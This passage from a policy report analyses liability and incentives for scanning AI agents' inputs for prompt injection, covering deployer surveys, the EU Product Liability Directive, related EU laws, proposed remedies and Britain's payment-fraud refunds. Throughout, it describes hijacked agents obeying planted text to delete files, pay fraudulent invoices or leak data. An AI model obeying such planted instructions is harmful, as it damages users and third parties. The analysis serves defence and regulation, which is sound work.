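| Check Point | 1,042 security and IT professionals, early 2026 | Organizations that can fully inspect AI traffic without slowing applications | 24% |
| Check Point | Same | Organizations with broadly deployed runtime controls, such as input validation | 17% |
| Darktrace | Sample size not given with the results | Organizations with "prompt filtering or other input/output controls" | 34% |
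| Gravitee | 750 technology executives in the US and UK, December 2025 | Agents "not actively monitored and not secured" | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Organizations highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents | 16% |

Much of the variation comes from how the surveys worded their questions. Darktrace let people choose every control their organization used, while Cybersecurity Insiders asked for the main one. A firm that filters prompts but relies mostly on written rules would count towards Darktrace's 34% but not towards the 23%. Words like "fully" and "broadly" also lower the Check Point figures. The Cloud Security Alliance measured confidence, which a firm could lack even if it scanned everything.

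Gravitee's figure describes agents instead of organizations. An article on longform.social gives the unmonitored share as 53% instead of 47%. The two figures add up to 100%, so somebody may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares. According to the article, Gravitee extrapolated its total of three million agents from an average of 36.9 agents per firm and about 85,000 large firms. Gravitee then applies the 47% to that total to get 1.5 million agents at risk. But if the 47% is an average across firms, a company with five agents counts as much as one with 500, and the true number of agents at risk could be quite different.

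Surveys from the same organization can disagree. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that 47% of respondents had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. Five days later, its *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) put the figure at 65%. Cybersecurity Insiders claims a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points for its survey, but such margins cover only random sampling error, not bias from the choice of questions or respondents.

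All five sponsors sell products that a worried reader might buy, which gives them a reason to publish alarming numbers. But the surveys could also overstate how much deployers check for prompt injection, because a deployer whose guardrail checks users' messages but not tool results could truthfully tell Darktrace that it filters prompts. So the surveys suggest that thorough checking is uncommon, but they don't show how often deployers check for indirect injection.

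### Whether cost explains low coverage

Cybersecurity Insiders also asked what holds AI security back. Business pressure to adopt AI faster than security can follow was the biggest barrier for 34% of respondents. Another 25% named a lack of skills, 21% older tools that can't interpret AI threats, and 14% budget. The question was about AI security in general, so the answers don't explain why a particular firm leaves its agent's email unscanned. Security staff may also be quicker to blame other departments than their own lack of skill.

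The price of scanning itself probably explains little. Budget came fourth, and 90% of respondents expected to spend more on AI security in the next 12 months. (The report's text says they had already increased their budgets, but the question was about the coming year.) This fits the Cline case, where scanning every issue would have cost about $3.

Delaying a launch can cost far more than scanning. In a survey of 152 IT and security leaders for Protegrity's *The State of AI Friction* (2026), 82.9% reported that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects, in most cases by a month or longer. If an agent that reads a million texts a month earns its deployer $5,000 a month, a one-month delay costs about as much as a year of scanning, including false alarms. Tsoy's model includes no reward for launching first, so it leaves out the form of competition that respondents complained about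 most.

Lack of staff and knowledge is also a plausible explanation. It came second among the barriers, and 57% of the 150 decision-makers in Okta's *Survey* (2026) described the effort of securing their agents, apps and workflows as "high". Okta and Protegrity both sell security products, and both samples are small, but the answers are consistent with the earlier estimate that setting up scans can cost a small firm more than running them for years.

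The evidence on false alarms is less direct. According to TechInformed, 71% of respondents in the Check Point survey reported more false positives. In the same survey, 42% said employees bypass controls that slow them down. Cybersecurity Insiders doesn't list false alarms among the main barriers. In the running example, though, the false alarms from a scan with a 1% false-alarm rate cost three times as much as its fees, so a manager who tried it might reasonably switch it off.

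Doubt that detectors work could have the same effect. Only 22% of respondents in the Check Point survey rated their web application firewalls effective against prompt injection. A dedicated scanner should do better than these firewalls, which filter traffic to websites, but published detection rates have often fallen sharply when attackers adapted. A deployer that believes a scan catches 30% of attacks instead of 80% expects a million scans to prevent $300 of harm to everyone, less than the $420 the scans cost. It would skip the scan even if it had to pay for all the harm.

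Some firms protect themselves in ways that a survey question about filters would not cover. More than 80% of organizations in the Protegrity survey at least occasionally deploy agents in a reduced form because of security concerns. If that means an agent can read invoices but not pay them, the restriction may prevent more harm than a scanner would.

So pressures such as lost time and scarce staff probably explain more of the low coverage than the price of scans does. The surveys can't show how much of it is due to other people bearing the losses, because hardly any manager would give that as a reason. That could be part of what respondents called business pressure, since a firm that had to pay for all the harm would be in less of a hurry to launch an unprotected agent. A better test would be to compare how much firms scan when they bear most of their agents' losses with how much they scan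 when they bear few.

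## The European Product Liability Directive

The European Union will soon make software companies bear some of the losses their faulty products cause. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets a person harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, and it counts software as a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by blaming the attacker or citing its terms of service. But the Directive excludes stolen money, leaked data and nearly all business losses, so it would do little for most of the victims described so far.

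The new rules cover products that enter the EU market, or are first used there, after December 8, 2026. (The original date was December 9, but a May correction, the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), moved it by a day.) Older products stay under the 1985 directive. An agent already on sale could still come under the new rules, because an update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new one. An update that lets an email assistant make payments might qualify, but a routine fix would not.

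### What a claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, taking into account the product's foreseeable use, the other products it will connect to, and cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. If an assistant deletes a user's files because of an instruction in a stranger's email, how hard the manufacturer tried to prevent this doesn't affect whether the assistant is defective.

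Under Article 13, the manufacturer owes the full amount even when a third party's act combines with a defect to cause the damage. The European Parliament and Council give the example of somebody exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which describes prompt injection well. But if the agent was as safe as the public may expect, it is not defective, and the victim has a claim only against the attacker, who is usually anonymous. A victim's own negligence, such as ignoring a security update, can reduce the payment.

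Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit its liability to the victim. Terms like Citi's, which treat whatever an agent does as authorized by the customer, would not protect an agent's manufacturer against a claim under the Directive.

A manufacturer also stays responsible as long as it can update the product. It can't argue that a weakness appeared only after the sale if the cause was its own software or a missing security update. It may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. But researchers have written about prompt injection for years, so this defence should work only for a new kind of attack, if at all.

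The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software such as Cline if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A manufacturer also isn't liable if someone else released the product against its will. That defence would fit version 2.3.0 of Cline's tool, which the attacker published with a stolen credential.

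### Getting the evidence

A consumer whose agent misbehaves rarely knows what the agent read. Under Article 9, once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence it holds. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. Article 10 allows several presumptions, which the manufacturer can try to rebut.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Possible example |
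|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | It withholds the log of what the agent read |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | A defect | The agent lacks a security feature that the law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | A defect | An agent asked to summarize one email deletes a photo library |
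| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | The causal link | An agent known to obey planted text deletes files after reading some |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever is likely | Nobody can explain why the model obeyed |

The last presumption could matter most for AI, because a claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works, or even how its workings make the case hard to prove.

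A manufacturer that keeps no log of what its agent read has nothing to disclose. Under the preamble, a lack of logging is grounds for presuming a defect only where another law requires logs. Destroying logs early might still be a poor strategy, since it strengthens the claimant's argument that proof is excessively difficult. The log may also belong to a model provider or scanning vendor that isn't a party to the case, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

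### Three losses

Suppose that planted text hijacks three agents and that a court would find each of them defective.

| What the agent does | Who wants compensation | Result under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a consumer's family photographs | The consumer | Covered, though the payment may be small |
| Sends €5,000 from a consumer's account to a thief | The consumer | Not covered |
| Deletes a firm's customer records | The firm or its customers | Not covered for either |

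The photographs qualify because Article 6 covers the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. The manufacturer has to pay the cost of restoring them, so it owes €300 if a specialist charges that much to recover them, and probably nothing if the consumer has a free backup. If they can't be recovered, most of the loss is sentimental, and national law decides whether the consumer is compensated for that. The Directive doesn't cover a photograph that the consumer also uses for work. The rule for physical property is more generous, as it excludes only things used exclusively for work. The Directive also drops the old €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

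The stolen €5,000 is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't result from an injury, damaged property or destroyed data. The preamble excludes such losses, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about money lost through AI agents. The thief took the money without damaging it, and the bank's records correctly show a payment, so it would not be very convincing to argue that the money is damaged property or that the attack corrupted the bank's data. The consumer can still sue for breach of contract or negligence, or seek a refund under European payment law. As under the American rules on account fraud, the refund depends largely on whether the customer authorized the payment.

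Article 6 covers all material losses that follow from destroyed private data. If the agent deleted the only copy of the key to a consumer's cryptocurrency wallet, the manufacturer would probably owe the value of the wallet, but it would owe nothing if the agent sent the same cryptocurrency to a thief. Attackers who want money have a reason to steal the cryptocurrency and hardly any reason to delete the key.

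The firm can't claim for its records because only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim under Article 5. Its customers may be natural persons, but they can't claim either, because the firm used the records professionally. If the agent leaks the records instead of deleting them, the customers may have a claim under data protection law, which the Directive doesn't affect.

The same limits would exclude most of the losses in the earlier cases, even if they had happened after the new rules took effect. The bookkeeping firm's client lost $40,000 of business money, and an attack like EchoLeak steals data without destroying it. Cline's users mostly lost time, although someone who had to pay to have a personal laptop cleaned might argue that the unwanted program had damaged it. The Directive does not change the deployer's share, *s*, of the excluded losses.

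### Whether leaving a scan off is a defect

The Directive doesn't mention scans for prompt injection. Suppose a company sells consumers an email agent that includes such a scan, but leaves it off by default to avoid delays and explains in the manual how to turn it on. The agent then obeys hidden text in an email and deletes a customer's photographs.

The consumer can argue that most people never change a default, so the manufacturer should have foreseen that consumers would use the agent without the scan. The manual gives the manufacturer little protection, since the European Parliament and Council state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Parliament and Council also expect manufacturers to design software to prevent hazardous behaviour.

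According to the directive's preamble, a product that relies on an internet connection could be defective if it doesn't stay safe when the connection drops. A similar argument seems to apply to an agent that fails open, for example by continuing to read email when it can't reach its scanner.

The manufacturer has some good replies. Under Article 7, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, and an agent with its scan on may simply be a better product. Scans also block harmless email and miss some attacks, so the public can hardly be entitled to expect an agent that nobody can fool. An agent that can't delete anything may be safe enough without a scan.

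The manufacturer can also dispute the causal link by arguing that the scan would have missed this email. If the email was kept, an expert can test this by scanning it. If the scan misses it, the consumer could drop the argument about defaults and claim instead that the agent is defective because it follows strangers' instructions. The same claim would apply to an agent whose scan was on, so scanning reduces the manufacturer's risk of causing damage but doesn't excuse it from liability for damage that still occurs.

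The consumer probably has the stronger case here, at least if the scan would have caught the email, because the manufacturer sold the agent to the public, gave it the power to delete files and had the safeguard ready. The case against the maker of a developer toolkit is weaker. Google's agent platform, for instance, logs detections without blocking anything by default, but its customers are professionals who can be expected to test and adjust the settings. Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the courts will have to settle when software faults lead to compensation.

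### When a deployer counts as a manufacturer

Under Article 4, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else make it, sells it under their own name, or develops it for their own use. Whether the bookkeeping firm is a manufacturer depends on how it got its agent.

If the firm subscribes to a finished agent and only chooses the settings, it is probably just a user. Januschewsky, who builds software but isn't a lawyer, takes the same view of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. If the firm offers its clients an assistant under its own name, it counts as the manufacturer even if another company wrote all the code.

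It is harder to classify a firm that builds an agent from a rented model, a few tools and a page of instructions, then uses it only in its own office. Januschewsky suggests that the tools he builds for himself fall outside the rules because he doesn't put them on the market. That may be too optimistic for a business, because the Directive also applies when a product is put "into service", which includes its first commercial use if it hasn't already been put on the market. But the preamble's examples are lifts, machinery and medical devices, so a court might hesitate to treat an office agent the same way.

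Someone who substantially modifies another company's product and then supplies it or puts it into service also becomes a manufacturer. Configuring an agent should arguably sometimes count as substantial modification, because the deployer decides whether the agent can delete files and whether it reads email from strangers, and those decisions can create most of the danger.

The directive's text makes that argument difficult to win. Unless other safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee. Switching off a scan increases the hazard, but a manufacturer that provides the switch has presumably foreseen its use. Connecting an agent meant for summaries to a tool that deletes files is more likely to count as substantial.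 A deployer that only turns off the scan would therefore usually avoid liability as a manufacturer, although a victim could still sue it for negligence under national law.

Several companies can be liable for the same damage. A rented model is a component of the finished agent, so if a defect in the model made the agent defective, the victim could claim the full amount from the model's provider. A scanner may also be a component, and when courts decide whether a product meant to prevent damage is defective, they consider partly whether it prevents that damage. But a scanning vendor isn't liable if the fault lies in the agent's design, for example because the deployer never sent tool results to the scanner. The companies can divide the compensation under national law and their contracts, so a large model provider may be able to pass its share back to a small deployer.

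Many agents come from American companies. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. A European firm that is the first to sell an American agent in the EU could therefore be liable as an importer even if it did not modify the agent.

### How far countries have got

National parliaments have to turn the Directive into law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Another 12 countries had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

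Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry sent out a draft in October, but as of December 4 the government had not put a bill before parliament. So at least four countries are ready, and others may have finished since August.

A consumer in a country that hasn't yet written the Directive into national law can't normally sue a company under the Directive itself. National courts would apply the old law, interpreting it in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows. Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old law, so a consumer might be able to claim for the photographs in Germany but not in Spain.

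National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the directive. Finland's draft omits the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption in the table. Denmark would let courts order a manufacturer to compile new documents from information it already has, while Finland would limit orders to existing evidence and rule out fines (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, updated by the law firm Covington in August 2026).

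### The neighbouring laws

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with the stolen money. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to win. It would have applied to businesses as well as consumers, and to any damage that national law covers, including financial losses. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output.

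The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes how recent incidents involving agents have renewed calls for such a law. But the centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about reviving the proposal, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

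Two other laws set security requirements in advance. The EU has postponed the relevant parts of one of them, the AI Act.

| Law | What begins | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | September 11, 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Liability for new products, where national law is ready | December 9, 2026 |
| AI Act | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) |
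| Cyber Resilience Act | Main security requirements | December 11, 2027 |
| AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks, including inputs designed to make a model go wrong, a category that should include prompt injection. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the instructions call for scanning tool results, a deployer that skips the scans would breach Article 26. The CV-scoring system in David C's example would be high-risk because the Act lists recruitment, but an agent that pays a bookkeeper's invoices probably wouldn't be. The 2026 amendment delayed the start of these duties for listed uses by 16 months but did not change the requirements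 for risk management and human oversight (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software more broadly. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) includes the Act's reporting duties among the new obligations for the third quarter of 2026. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The authorities may therefore learn more about how often injections succeed, but insurers and deployers will benefit only if that information becomes public.

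From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require products to come with secure default settings, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. A consumer agent sold with its scan turned off might violate that requirement, and a court could then presume it defective under the Product Liability Directive. But an agent that runs entirely in the cloud may fall outside the Act, which covers remote processing mainly when it supports a product that the customer installs or buys.

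## Regulatory responses compared on one deployment

The European directive raises the deployer's share of the loss for only a few kinds of harm. Lawmakers could instead make deployers pay for the whole loss, make model providers pay, or require scans. The 4,000-character tool result from the opening section offers a way to compare these remedies. Scanning a million such texts costs $420, including $100 from false alarms, and prevents $800 of harm. A deployer therefore scans if it bears at least 52.5% of the loss. Full liability is enough to make it scan, but an equal split with another party is not, because scanning would then save the deployer $400, $20 less than it costs.

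Free scans, like those under Google's prepaid allowance in the earlier example, would also work, even for a deployer that pays only a fifth of the loss.

A remedy can also go wrong by making firms scan when scanning costs more than it saves. The table therefore includes one case in which attacks are ten times rarer and another in which the false-alarm rate rises to 1%.

| Remedy | Running example | Rarer attacks | More false alarms |
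|---|---|---|---|
| Society's gain from scanning a million texts | $380 | −$340 | −$520 |
| None (deployer pays a fifth) | No scan | No scan | No scan |
| Deployer pays half | No scan | No scan | No scan |
| Deployer pays everything | Scan | No scan | No scan |
| Provider pays at least half and runs the scan | Scan | No scan | Wasteful scan |
| Free scans (deployer pays a fifth) | Scan | No scan | No scan |
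| Compulsory scans | Scan | Wasteful scan | Wasteful scan |

A deployer that pays for everything weighs the same costs and benefits as society, so it gets all three cases right. Free scans do as well here, but only because the deployer's share is small. If it had free scans and full liability, it would scan any text with more than a 0.125-in-a-million chance of carrying an attack, while society gains only above 0.525 in a million. (This treats Amazon's price as the true cost of a scan. If much of the price is profit, free scans waste less.)

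The remedies also need different information, and firms could get around each of them in different ways.

| Remedy | Who must observe what | How firms could game it | Effect on small deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Courts: the risk, the scan's quality and its costs | Keep few records | Lawsuits cost a lot for their size |
| Strict liability | Courts: the cause and size of the loss | Run the agent through a company with no money | One loss could bankrupt them |
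| Provider liability | Courts: whether the model or the deployer's set-up failed | Block too much harmless text | No scans to set up, but more false alarms |
| Minimum standard | Regulators: what each deployer scans, and how strictly | Scan safe text, or loosen the threshold | Setting up scans may cost more than it saves |
| Scans in the model's price | Regulators: the quality of the included scan | Include a cheap, weak one | Large savings in staff time |
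| Disclosure | Clients: which sources the deployer scans | Report one flattering total | Extra paperwork |
| Incident reporting | Regulators: attacks that deployers discover | Avoid looking for attacks | Staff time, for rare events |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers: whether scans run | Give false answers on the application | Premiums that may not reward scanning |

### Making the deployer pay

Under negligence law, a deployer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave American courts a famous test for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, was less than the probability of an accident, *P*, times the resulting loss, *L*:

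*B < P·L*.

For a scan, *B* is $420 per million texts and the right-hand side is the $800 of harm the scan would prevent. This comparison is the same as society's condition in the opening section, so a deployer that skipped the scan would be negligent in the running example but not in either variation.

A court could easily miscalculate, though. If it counted the $320 price but overlooked the false alarms, it would find deployers negligent even with a 1% false-alarm rate, and they would start scanning wastefully to protect themselves. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses that Hand's test requires. Similarly, if a firm ran Model Armor without blocking anything, the log could show that the scanner flagged an invoice before the agent paid it. That would help the victim but give careless firms a reason not to keep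 logs.

Strict liability makes most of these estimates unnecessary because the deployer pays whether or not it was careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous species is strictly liable for the harm it does. The paper acknowledges that users may have no warning if an agent has never misbehaved before. This matters less for prompt injection, since deployers already know that agents are vulnerable to it.

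In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. They approve of a German ruling in June that made Google liable for its AI search summaries, and of an earlier decision against Air Canada, which had argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own promises. They accept that liability may make some uses of agents unprofitable. Their examples mostly involve false statements rather than hijacked agents, but their reasoning seems to extend to a bookkeeping agent that a thief has tricked.

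In the example, strict liability would raise the deployer's costs from $200 to $620 per million texts, with $420 going to scanning and $200 to attacks the scan misses. An agent that can't earn that much does more harm than good, so shutting it down would be right. Under negligence law, a deployer that scanned could leave the $200 in losses from missed attacks with the victims, so it would have less reason to limit what the agent can do.

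Either rule works only if victims recover their money. If they identify the deployer and win compensation for only half of their losses, the deployer bears 50% of the losses under "full" liability and still doesn't scan. A small firm's share can be low even when every victim sues. The bookkeeping firm with $15,000 in the bank could pay only 37.5% of a $40,000 claim. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes putting agents inside limited-liability companies, which could let owners deliberately keep too little money in the company to pay claims. According to the paper, though, existing legal doctrines can sometimes make the owners liable.

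How courts divide the blame may also affect whether a deployer scans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, includes a benchmark in which the AI system is 15% at fault. If the deployer takes on that 15%, it bears 55% of the total fault, but if the user or victim takes it on, the deployer bears 40%. In the running example, a 55% share is just enough to make scanning worthwhile, while 40% is too little.

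American law is moving unevenly towards deployer liability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly addressing liability for agents' actions, and advises deployers to assume that they will pay by default. California has barred defendants from arguing that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers rogue agents.

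### Making the provider pay

An equal split of the loss works better if the model provider runs the scan. The provider would spend $320 to save $400, and the deployer would save another $400 while bearing $100 in false-alarm costs, so both would gain. Under the same split, a deployer that had to bear the full $420 cost to save $400 would skip the scan.

The provider doesn't bear the cost of false alarms, so at a 1% rate it would still gain $80 from scanning, even though the false alarms would cost the deployer $1,000. Deployers could complain or change providers, but a provider liable for the whole loss might accept losing some of them. The provider also can't easily tell a price list from a stranger's invoice, so it may scan both.

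Current contracts leave providers with little to pay. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. A bookkeeping firm that spends $50 a month on a model could usually recover no more than $600 of its $40,000 loss. Those terms don't bind the firm's client, but a client who sues the provider directly may face other obstacles. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that legal gaps remain, especially for model developers.

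Members of Congress proposed two changes in October. The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits against AI developers by people outside the contract (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The second bill responds to agents that attack other people's systems, so it may not help someone whose own agent pays a false invoice.

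*Delegation Rights* (2026) would divide responsibility by what each party controls. The provider would be responsible for missing logs and for actions outside the agent's instructions, while account holders would be responsible for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding warnings. The provider would presumably bear the loss from a payment caused by planted text, which gives it a reason to prevent injections. However, it could try to shift that loss to account holders by showing them so many warnings that they override them out of habit.

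Providers could also include scans in the price of the model without accepting liability. No official proposal for agents appears to require this, although Google already does it in Gemini Enterprise. On Amazon's figures, scanning would add about 7% to the input bill for a mid-priced model and 66% for a cheap one. Customers whose agents read only safe documents would subsidize the rest. Letting customers switch the scans off for a discount would avoid this, but it would bring back selective scanning.

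### Requiring a minimum standard

A direct requirement to scan avoids lawsuits but treats very different deployers alike. If an agent reads 10,000 texts a month, scanning them benefits society by $3.80 a month after subtracting the cost of false alarms. At that rate, the $360 in staff time estimated earlier for setting up scans would take almost eight years to recover. At a million texts a month, it would take less than a month. A rule that applied only above some volume, or only to the platforms that small firms use, would make more sense than one for everybody.

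A safe harbour protects firms from liability if they meet a standard. If scanning freed the deployer from all liability, the deployer would save its share of the full $1,000 of harm, including the $200 the scan misses. The share of harm it must bear for scanning to be worthwhile would fall from 52.5% to 42%, so an equal split would be enough. But victims would bear the $200 themselves, and a deployer with no liability would choose the cheapest scan and the loosest threshold that qualified.

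*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a less rigid version, in which private bodies with revocable licences test AI products. Courts would presume that the makers of products that pass took due care, but could still hear evidence that they hadn't. Without such a law, Trout and colleagues expect that certification alone would almost never settle a negligence case in the United States.

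Virginia considered licensing verification bodies. The Virginia Senate's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have made verification voluntary and revoked a body's licence if technology made its methods obsolete or if a product it had verified caused the kind of harm verification was meant to prevent. The committee's version gave verified firms no legal protection, so they would have needed some other reason to apply. The legislature chose a study instead, due by November 1, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026).

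In January, the federal standards agency NIST published a notice asking for advice on securing agents (Federal Register, 2026). Most respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to extend existing security frameworks instead of creating a new one, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). By May, NIST was drafting security baselines for several types of AI, including agents (Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, 2026). NIST's frameworks are voluntary, but Trout and colleagues expect American courts to consult them when deciding what reasonable care means.

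### Disclosure, incident reports and compulsory insurance

Disclosure works only if the people it informs can respond to it. Scanning costs the deployer in the example a net $260 per million texts, so clients would have to pay that much more for the service. They would be willing to pay this if they bore at least 32.5% of the loss. If the victims are mostly outsiders, such as suppliers whose bank details leak, clients have little reason to pay. Detailed disclosure can also help attackers, because a firm that admits it doesn't scan PDFs tells them where to hide instructions.

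Incident reporting doesn't change the deployer's share of the loss either, so in the running example a deployer that already knows the chance of an attack will still skip the scan. Reports would be more useful to a firm that thinks one in a million texts in its mailbox is an attack when the true rate is five in a million. Even a deployer that bears a fifth of the loss gains from scanning when the rate is above 2.6 in a million.

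Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, as American securities rules require for cyberattacks, and a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's system for aviation. Limiting the duty to severe incidents may lose little information. In the earlier example of missing records, reporting only the largest attack still gave nearly the right expected loss. The bigger gap would be thefts that nobody notices, since a firm that doesn't look for attacks has nothing to report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour that could help by lowering penalties for firms that audit themselves, disclose what they find and fix it promptly.

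Compulsory insurance is most useful alongside strict liability, because it pays victims when a small deployer can't. *Delegation Rights* suggests that makers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a system in which every agent has liability cover. Insurance would fully compensate the bookkeeping firm's client, but it might not make the firm scan. Even if the firm were liable for everything, scanning 10,000 texts a month would save its insurer only $96 a year, which is too little to pay for an audit. The insurer would therefore probably charge a flat premium, and the firm would save nothing by scanning. A compulsory scheme would also have to limit the AI exclusions that insurers have been adding to their policies.

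### Britain's refund rule for payment fraud

Britain has tried splitting losses between two firms that could each help prevent them. In authorised push payment fraud, a thief tricks someone into sending him money. Since October 7, 2024, the victim's bank or payment firm has had to refund the money, usually within five business days, and the firm that received the payment has had to pay half of the refund. Previously, many sending firms refunded victims under a voluntary code, but receiving firms generally paid nothing.

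The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. The regulator had planned to cap refunds at £415,000 per claim but lowered the cap to £85,000 after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. A firm can deduct up to £100 from each claim and can refuse customers who were not cautious enough, but it can do neither if a customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to avoid. The rule generally excludes payments abroad, to cryptocurrency exchanges and between a customer's own accounts.

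The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, or 88% of the money they lost to scams the rule covers. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned from Frontier Economics, found that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65% when uncovered scams are included. It also found that scam losses on Britain's main instant-payment system were about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

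The best evidence that the rule contributed comes from differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by no more than 23%, and some not at all. This fits the incentives, since the worst firms had the most to pay under the rule. But firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve the next, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there were no exempt firms to compare them with.

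The firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. That benefit could disappear, because losses to scams involving payments abroad rose by £39 million over the same period. If the rule caused all of that increase, and if scams that victims report late fell as much as the others, the net result would range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics still expects an overall benefit, because scams would probably have increased without the rule.

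Britain also began publishing each large bank's fraud figures in 2023. Frontier Economics found little sign that this directly changed the banks' efforts to prevent fraud, and no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers. This suggests that disclosure of scanning may also have little effect, especially since scanning is harder for customers to understand than a refund rate.

Refunds don't seem to have made customers careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution, although some told Frontier Economics that the exception was hard to use. But only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so most had no reason to behave differently, and the test of moral hazard will be more convincing once more people know about it. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, so further changes are likely.

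Some of this would carry over to AI agents. An equal split can work if each party has its own precaution that prevents harm worth at least twice its cost. With bank payments, the sending bank can question a payment, and the receiving bank can close a thief's account. A scan in the running example falls just short of that threshold, preventing harm worth only 1.9 times its cost. Attackers would also move to whatever the rule didn't cover, as they may have done with foreign payments.

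Other features of the British system would be hard to copy. A payment has a definite amount and the victim eventually notices the loss, but a data leak may have no price, and its victim may not know about it. Regulators could cover 95% of payments by collecting data from 23 firms, whereas a rule for deployers might apply to every small business with an agent. The British rule also covers people who were deceived into authorising a payment, and it isn't clear that a customer qualifies if a thief deceives only the customer's agent.

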